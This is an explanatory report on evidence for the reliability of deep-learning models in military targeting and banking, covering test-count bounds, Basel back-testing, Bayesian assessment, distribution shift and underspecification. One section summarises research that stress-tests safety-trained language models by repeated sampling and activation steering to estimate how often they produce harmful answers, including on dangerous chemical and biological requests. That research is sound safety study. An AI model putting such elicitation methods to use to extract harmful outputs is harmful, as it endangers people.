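# Evidence for the reliability of deep-learning models in defence and finance: what testing can show and what inspecting the model adds

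## What reliability means for a deep-learning model in defence or finance

A deep-learning model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that an automatic procedure tunes on examples. Armed forces use such models to pick out vehicles in radar and drone imagery. Banks use them to score loan applicants, price contracts and spot fraud. A wrong output can kill people in defence and lose large sums in finance, so anyone who relies on a model needs to know how often it will go wrong.

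Reliability is the probability that a model does what it is meant to do over a stated number of uses in stated conditions. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the model gives an unacceptable output. If the failure rate is p and failures are independent, the reliability over n uses is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on average once in a thousand uses therefore has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand uses without a failure. The formula is only a rough guide when failures cluster, as a learned model's often do because one weakness affects every similar input. The failure rate also depends on the conditions, so a rate measured over desert may not hold over snow.

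The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, defines accuracy and robustness in its glossary but not reliability. Its nearest equivalent is its first condition for trusting a model, which is that the model, when used correctly, "will dependably do well what it is designed to do". The Department also explains that the traditional measure of reliability, mean time between failures, suits mechanical parts, which wear out at rates engineers can project, better than software, which does not wear out. It describes the errors of machine-learning models as "unpredictable, both in timing and in magnitude", so testers will have to define "new metrics for model and system reliability".

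Accuracy is the figure that developers quote most often, and it is easy to mistake for reliability. For a model that sorts inputs into categories, it is the proportion of test outputs that are correct. If one radar image in a hundred shows a missile launcher, a model that always answers "no launcher" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every launcher. Accuracy counts all errors alike, whereas a failure rate depends on first deciding which errors are unacceptable. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a chemical-agent detector whose developers earn their bonus for catching attacks. The developers penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops cannot use the detector.

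Robustness concerns the worst case. The Department defines it as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance whatever the input or mission. A model can be reliable without being robust if the inputs that make it fail hardly ever occur. In war, however, an enemy who discovers such an input will produce it on purpose, and the old failure rate will no longer apply. Engineers also cannot easily tell in advance which inputs will cause failure. They know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but the Department notes that for most machine-learning models no theory predicts where such changes occur.

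Fairness depends on how a model's failures are distributed across groups of people. A credit model might fail on 1 per cent of applicants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and on 11 per cent of everyone else. Its overall failure rate of 2 per cent does not show the difference. A model that fails at the same high rate in every group is fair in this narrow sense but still useless.

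### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network operates only on numbers. A radar image enters as a grid of brightness values, a loan application as a list of figures such as income and existing debt. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total:

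a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and no constant. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give a total of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the unit passes 0.4 to the next layer. If the second input rises to 0.4, the total falls to −0.2 and the unit passes on zero.

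The network's activations are the numbers its units pass on. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed until the model is retrained. The last layer produces one number for each possible answer. A target recogniser typically converts these numbers into scores that add up to one and chooses the answer with the highest score. According to the Department of Defense, a computer-vision model has hundreds of millions of adjustable values, and a language model has billions.

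Training software sets the values of these weights automatically, starting from random numbers. It runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. Whatever rule the finished network uses to tell a tank from a lorry is spread across the weights, and no engineer wrote it. In conventional software, including older AI that follows hand-written rules, a tester who finds a fault can look for the line of code that caused it. A learned model has no such line, and its individual weights rarely have a meaning that a person could state.

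Finance offers a clean comparison because bankers had good formulas before they had networks. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, and the standard formula for pricing one, Black–Scholes, is simple to compute. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) separates two uses of networks. In the first, a network speeds up a calculation that people already understand. In 1994, for example, researchers trained one on simulated data to reproduce Black–Scholes. An evaluator can check such a network against the formula at any point. In the second, the network replaces the formula and learns pricing relationships directly from market data. The evaluator then has no independent right answer to check it against, and the model can absorb errors in the data.

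### Single-purpose models and large language models

Target recognisers and credit scorers are single-purpose models. They take one kind of input and return one of a fixed set of answers or a single number, so an evaluator can define failure in advance and count failures over a test set. A large language model (LLM), such as Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is also made of weights, layers and activations, but its basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Users then apply it to summaries, code, legal questions or target lists. The Department of Defense points out that such models often serve purposes quite different from those their developers trained them for, and that testers may have to establish which other tasks a model is reliable for.

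This makes the definition of reliability harder to apply. The evaluator has to choose the task, decide whether one use means one sentence or one complete report, and decide how much error to tolerate in a mostly correct answer. A list of fifty targets with one wrong coordinate could count as a single failure or as a failure rate of 2 per cent. Results for one task also transfer poorly to others. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may well do better, but a spread that wide shows that a single reliability figure for "the model" would mean little.

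Any reliability figure applies to only one version of a model, because each retraining changes performance by an amount that, according to the Department of Defense, nobody can generally predict. Kane and Chaudhry also describe narrow military systems as fixed once fielded and generative models as constantly changing. This slightly overstates the difference, since developers retrain single-purpose models too. New versions of LLMs do arrive faster, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adopting leading models within 30 days of their release.

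### A target recogniser and a credit model

A radar target recogniser on an aircraft uses a neural network to assign each vehicle in a radar image of the ground to a type on a fixed list. It fails if it labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, a launcher as a lorry, or a friendly vehicle as hostile. Confusing two types of enemy tank may have no consequences if the crew would treat both the same way. If the network must choose a type from the list, it will mislabel any vehicle that isn't on it, sometimes with a high score.

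A false identification endangers the people near the vehicle, while a miss endangers the crew and the troops they protect. The crew may discover a missed launcher within minutes, when it fires, or never. A mistaken strike is discovered only if somebody examines the site, and even then the cause may remain unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the US cruise missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely explanation. Anyone investigating a mistaken strike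 has to separate the model's errors from those in the data and in the human review.

A credit model uses an applicant's financial history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. If it assigns a 5 per cent risk to each of a hundred applicants and about five default, the forecast was accurate for that group, so a single default does not show that the model failed. The model fails when the share of defaults in a group differs from the forecast by more than the bank can accept, or when the bank's cut-off excludes applicants who would have repaid. Bad loans lose the lender money and take months or years to surface. Wrongful refusals harm the applicant and mostly go undetected, because the bank never makes the loan that would have shown the model was wrong.

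An investment model, such as one that prices options and hedges them (makes offsetting trades to limit losses), fails when losses exceed the risk it reported. The bank and its clients bear those losses and see them within a day as prices move, but they cannot quickly tell whether a loss came from a bad model or bad luck. Cohen and colleagues trace this problem to the data: markets have followed only one path through history, so nobody can observe how the model would have performed on others, and training data from a calm period may include few crises or none.

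A network can also fail by doing worse than the simple method it replaced. Cohen and colleagues report a test by Ruf and Wang in which the benchmark was 0.9 times the standard Black–Scholes hedge for options to buy and 1.1 times for options to sell. With daily trading, this rule outperformed 14 of 16 models, including all the supervised neural networks. The test ignored trading costs and covered a single period, which may have kept the networks from showing an advantage, so it does not establish whether the rule would also outperform them on a large portfolio.

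### How widely armed forces and banks use these models

Defence officials counted 378 AI use cases across the US Department of Defense as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which the Department employs AI, and the ones GAO examined ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The count indicates how widely the Department uses AI, but not how heavily. The Maven Smart System alone has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage by computer vision. The software company Palantir has since turned it into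 a platform that merges many sources of intelligence and proposes targets and ways to attack them.

According to several accounts, the US military used a language model in that process during its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite a *Washington Post* report. As summarised in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), that report says that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, and that Maven and Claude had proposed "hundreds" during the planning, with coordinates and a ranking. The lower figure comes from two unnamed people. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that a Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg on the record that AI tools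 help to screen incoming data, but declined to name the tools. Manson's unnamed sources listed Claude among the language models on Maven.

Later, in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited a different model in a sworn court declaration. He said that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he praised the efficiency that a government version of Grok had brought. The declaration was part of a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centre (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*), so Stanley had reason to stress Grok's importance. His account is also hard to reconcile with CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, which describes Claude as the only large-scale AI system that had so far operated on the Department's classified systems. There is good evidence that language models formed part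 of the targeting software, but it remains unsettled which model did what, and for how many targets.

These counts do not measure reliability, because the number of targets struck does not show how many were the right ones. In November, former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed, but this is an impression and does not include a failure rate.

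The best official figures on AI in finance come from Britain, but they are becoming dated. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were already using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, a class of large general-purpose models that includes LLMs, made up 17 per cent of use cases. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the two authorities opened a new survey in 2026 and expected results by the end of the year.

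### What an evaluator can get at

How much anyone can learn about a model's reliability depends partly on what the owner or supplier lets them examine. Access comes in degrees.

| Level of access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send in chosen inputs and read the final answers |
| Outputs with scores | Also read the numerical score the model gives each possible answer |
| Read-only internals | Also record activations while the model runs, and trace how they respond to a change in the input |
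| Full weights | Also read and alter weights and activations, run the altered model, and retrain it |

Black-box tests, such as benchmarks and back-tests (trial runs on past market data), need only the model's outputs. Full white-box access, which means being able to read and alter the model, requires the weights. Researchers disagree about how many more faults this access reveals. A supplier can hand over the weights but withhold the training data and development records. Some checks need both the weights and the data. For example, an evaluator may have to retrain a credit model without one item of information to find out how much the model depends on it.

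Many users are in the top rows of the table. Third parties supplied a third of the AI use cases in the British survey, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of what they had deployed. Armed forces can be in the same position with their contractors. The Department of Defense warns that the data rights it traditionally buys may not include access to a model's training data or features, and it wants testers to advise contracting officers on how those rights affect the cost and schedule of testing.

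## How much reliability a record of passed tests can prove

The simplest evidence for a model is a run of tests without a failure. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, its reliability over n uses. A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below p therefore needs enough tests that a model as bad as p would rarely pass them all. "Rarely" conventionally means at most 5 per cent of the time:

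(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this a bound with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent means that the procedure passes a model with failure rate p at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this model is good enough, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

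If one failure occurs, the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05, and n rises to about 4.7/p.

| Claimed failure rate below | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,742 gives a bad model two chances to pass. For a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, this raises the chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

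Suppose a radar target recogniser identifies 3,000 vehicles in trials without an error. The trials support the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but nothing stronger. If it makes 1,000 identifications a day in the field, it could still average nearly one error a day.

The bound is even weaker for the failures that matter most. If only one trial vehicle in a hundred was a missile launcher, the recogniser was tested on just 30 launchers, and the tester can claim only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 10. Good models can also easily fail the test. A recogniser that fails once in 3,000 uses is three times better than the claim requires, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. A 95 per cent chance would require a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

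### The Basel back-test

Banks have a standard test of this kind for the models that estimate their trading losses, whether or not those models are neural networks. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. If a bank's one-day value at risk is £10 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than £10 million on only 1 trading day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, requires banks to compare this figure with their results over the past 250 trading days. Each day on which the loss exceeds the figure is called an exception.

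An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 days, so the supervisor checks whether there are too many. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, which normally has no consequences. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (formerly called yellow), where the bank must hold more capital against its trading risks. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor raises the capital requirement further or may forbid the use of the model.

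The model's coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within its figure. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the probability of each number of exceptions at several levels of true coverage, assuming that the days are independent. At 98 per cent coverage, losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are then 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 per cent. They add up to 43.9 per cent, and a direct binomial calculation gives the same total. Adding up the Committee's other probabilities in the same way gives the chance of landing in each zone:

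| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.7% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the boundary so that fewer accurate models fail would let more inaccurate ones pass, and vice versa. The Committee acknowledges that no single threshold makes both errors unlikely, so it uses three zones. It also sets the penalties in the amber zone to offset the probable error. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98 per cent coverage and raise the capital multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, roughly the increase needed to restore 99 per cent coverage if daily results follow a normal distribution. The supervisor can therefore adjust the bank's capital requirement without having to prove whether the model is right.

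The limit for individual trading desks is much more lenient. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level. By the Committee's probabilities, a model with only 95 per cent coverage would stay within that limit in about half of all years. A second count, at the 97.5 per cent level, gives the supervisor another chance to detect such a model.

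More data would make the test more accurate, but a bank gets only one result a day. It would need between six and seven years of results to distinguish 98 from 99 per cent coverage with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, and few banks keep the same model and a similar portfolio for that long.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some uses demand failure rates far below anything in the first table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that a civil airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

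In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing a system to that standard would take. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. On average, a single copy on test would take about 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. Both papers are about conventional software, but this part of their argument uses only the program's outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network.

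Engineers cannot count on reaching the target faster by fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward, because frequent faults appear early and the remaining ones hardly ever appear. Butler and Finelli projected the trend in data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system, whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

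Redundancy does not solve this problem either. If two versions of a program each failed independently once in 10,000 uses, both would fail together only once in 100 million. Both papers reject the assumption of independence, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. The same objection applies to neural networks trained on similar data.

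Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a rule about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion of the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch the system run that long without failing, or have very strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

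*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without either would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on those two measures.

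### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures are valid only if the test cases are independent, the model stays the same, the cases match those the model handles in use, and the tester judges every output correctly. In practice, a model update or an adversary can violate any of these conditions.

A test set of 3,000 radar images, fifty from each of sixty flights, amounts to only sixty trials if one weakness, such as poor performance at a certain viewing angle, decides the result for a whole flight. The tester can then claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 20. Retraining may remove that weakness and create another, so the new version's failures may cluster differently. An enemy who keeps exploiting one weakness will also cause long runs of failures.

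A record of clean trials also stops applying once the model is updated. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty fix can make a program, and that only a long period of failure-free running can show that a fix was sound. The Pentagon's requirement to adopt leading models within 30 days of release leaves little time for that. A team that can judge 100 outputs a day can check 3,000 in those 30 days, enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if none fails. An adversary can also alter the model by planting data in the field that the developers then use to retrain it.

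The assumption that the test matches use is usually the weakest of the four, because conditions in use differ from those in the test (distribution shift). A new version of the model may widen the difference if people start using it in ways that nobody tested. When an adversary chooses the inputs, the useful measure is how much effort it takes to find one that makes the model fail.

Errors in judging the outputs weaken the bound in direct proportion. If the judge notices only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Even a trading loss needs interpretation, because fee income can hide a loss that the model should have predicted, and trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model was never meant to predict. The Basel Committee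 therefore requires banks to count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed, and to use the higher count. After an update, a judge who has learned the old version's typical mistakes may overlook new ones. A good decoy may deceive the analyst as well as the recogniser, so that the tester records a failure as a pass.

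### Where testing is enough, and how prior evidence reduces it

Many financial models don't need very low failure rates. Suppose a lender has 10,000 completed loans, each of which its model gave a 5 per cent risk of default. If the model is right, the observed share of defaults will fall between about 4.6 and 5.4 per cent in 95 per cent of such samples, so a true rate of 6 per cent would be easy to detect. This again assumes independence, here that borrowers default independently of one another, which is false in a recession, when many default together.

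Butler and Finelli allow an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run ten times a second, needs about 1.3 years of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion target. A credit model partly fits this description, because a bank can run years of old applications through it in an afternoon but must still wait for the outcomes of new loans. Value-at-risk models benefit less, since the bank cannot speed up the market.

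When the target is stricter, a tester can combine the test results with what is already known about the model. In Bayesian statistics, the tester starts with a prior, a distribution that shows how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. A complete prior is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester needs only a few statements that the evidence can support, and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that no other prior consistent with those statements can produce a lower confidence.

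Suppose the tester wants 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and can justify 90 per cent confidence in advance that it is below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^n

These odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence, after 830 tests instead of 2,995. If the tester can justify only 50 per cent confidence in advance, the same calculation requires 3,270 tests, slightly more than the simple bound, so prior evidence reduces the number of tests needed only when it is strong.

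A failure during the test is much more damaging under this method. The most pessimistic prior consistent with the tester's statement now places the whole 90 per cent on a failure rate of exactly zero, which a single failure rules out. Only the other 10 per cent is left, and it lies above the limit, so no later run of successes can restore any confidence unless the tester can justify a more specific statement at the start. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports this result for some settings of the method, and contrasts it with a common standard prior (the Beta distribution), under which enough failure-free operation always restores confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when tests are correlated and prior evidence is weak, a conservative tester can become less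 confident as successes accumulate, because the successes also fit a program that is not quite good enough.

The method therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Littlewood and Strigini found a developer's past record too weak a source, because after ten successes in ten projects, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh only an 11/12 probability of success. Evidence from inside a neural network could help justify prior confidence, but only if someone had shown how well that evidence predicts failures.

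### Forecasting failures that did not occur in the test

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted output, which gives more information than recording a pass or a failure. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

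The researchers converted each question's probability p of producing a harmful answer into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise in equal steps each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of questions. For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a 2 in a billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 5 in a million. If the scores rise in equal steps, the worst in 10,000 has a chance of about 6 in 10,000, and the worst in 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 100.

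Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. Using two Claude models and their untuned base versions, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to predict 90,000. But some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high.

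To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source and simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model's replies, and neither condition holds in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They point to rare kinds of prompt missing from the small sample, which no forecaster can predict if common prompts carry little information about them. Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst cases lie on the line. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about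 60. On the real prompts, after a gentler form of retraining, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test misses when it samples only one answer per question. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests. It looked as safe as another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on single answers, but less safe after repeated sampling. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

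Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common by steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs. They then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, known as importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needed only 500 answers to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

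In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) read the model's activations partway through an answer, without altering the model, and allocate more samples to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. They report that this is more efficient than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer who sees only its outputs must use plain repeated sampling.

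## Why a high test score may not predict behaviour in use

A clean test record is evidence of how a model will behave in use only if the test inputs resemble those in use, the answer key is correct, and the model handles test inputs as it would any others. If any of these conditions fails, running more trials does not help, because the extra trials have the same fault.

### Right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere

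Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. For example, a radar target recogniser might fail on 1 per cent of images taken over desert and 20 per cent of those taken over snow. On a test set that is 95 per cent desert and 5 per cent snow, it fails about 2 per cent of the time. In a winter campaign where those proportions are reversed, it fails about 19 per cent of the time. An evaluator who had recorded the two rates separately could have forecast this by weighting each rate by how often its condition was expected to occur. This method doesn't work for conditions that the test didn't include.

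The relation between an input and the right answer can change too. Two loan applicants with identical files, one applying in 2019 and the other in 2020, may have had very different chances of losing their jobs, and reweighting old results would not reveal the difference. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) separates this kind of change from changes in the inputs, using Brazilian credit data from the credit bureau Experian. Applicants' characteristics had been drifting since the start of the period. After February 2020, as the pandemic reached Brazil, changes in how many people defaulted and in how default depended on their characteristics accounted for a larger share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that relief measures by banks and credit bureaus were responsible.

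A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no real connection to that answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks drawn around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. A radar recogniser can similarly come to depend on the ground clutter around a vehicle. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the shortcut is present in both and raises the test score.

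Any network trained to score as high as possible on those skin images would learn to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues' main finding is about a less obvious problem, which they call underspecification. Many different rules may fit the training data and pass the test equally well, so which one the network learns depends on chance. To show this, they trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted copies of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

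| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The fall in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift. The last column shows underspecification. The 50 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied well over ten times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, nearly all models trained this way would score between 15 and 24 per cent on these. A model's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones.

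The same thing happened with a network designed for clinical use, which grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions on images from four types of camera and tested them on images from a fifth. Two versions gave almost equally accurate risk estimates on the first four types but differed markedly on the fifth. The standard test contained 3,712 images, enough to support fairly strong claims about the four types used in training, but a hospital with the fifth type could not have used the results to choose between the two versions.

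An experimental US Air Force target recogniser became much less accurate when its input changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account of the test given in December 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program performed well under perfect conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was still 90 per cent.

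A crew who trusted that confidence would expect 10 errors in 100 identifications but get about 75. The scores gave no warning because a network computes them from the same activations as its answer, and nothing in a standard network's calculation measures how far an image lies from the training images. Simpson's figures are a spoken estimate, and he did not give the number of trials or the accuracy under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the failure.

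Simpson blamed the training data. The obvious remedy is more varied data, but Defense One reports that armed forces often have plenty of images from one angle and very few from any other, and cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. These can differ from real images in new ways, so if a recogniser is trained and tested on them, there may be another shift in the data when it is used in the field.

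Banks faced a large distribution shift in 2020. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, surveyed banks operating in Britain that August, and around 35 per cent reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Unemployment rose and lenders let borrowers postpone mortgage payments, so banks had to recalibrate both these models and their traditional ones. The sample was only 26 banks, but they held about 88 per cent of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey did not measure how much worse the models became. It also covered all kinds of machine learning, and deep learning is less dominant in lending than in imaging. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*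 (2026) cites a comparison in which gradient boosting, a simpler method, generally did better than deep learning on tables of credit data.

A more detailed example is Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model assesses borrowers for banks and investors. Government stimulus payments in 2020 led to a large fall in defaults on most types of loan, and their end in late 2021 led to a large rise. In *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Upstart's chief executive, Girouard (2022), wrote that the company expected 12 of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors to do better than planned and five to do worse. He nevertheless maintained that the model had "never been more accurate", because borrowers it graded as riskier still defaulted more often at every level of conventional credit score.

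Both statements can be true, because a model may rank applicants in the right order while underestimating how many in each grade will default. Measures that depend only on the ranking would miss this error, but investors lose money when more borrowers default than predicted. Girouard was defending his company's product and chose the measure, but he also conceded that no such model can reliably predict major economic events or changes of policy. Almost any lending model would have looked cautious in a back-test on loans from 2020.

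### Faulty tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or automatic marking. It overstates a model's ability if the answers have leaked into the training data, and understates it if the marking rejects correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of how well language models write software, had both faults. It contains 500 problems from real open-source projects and uses automated tests to check a model's repairs to the code.

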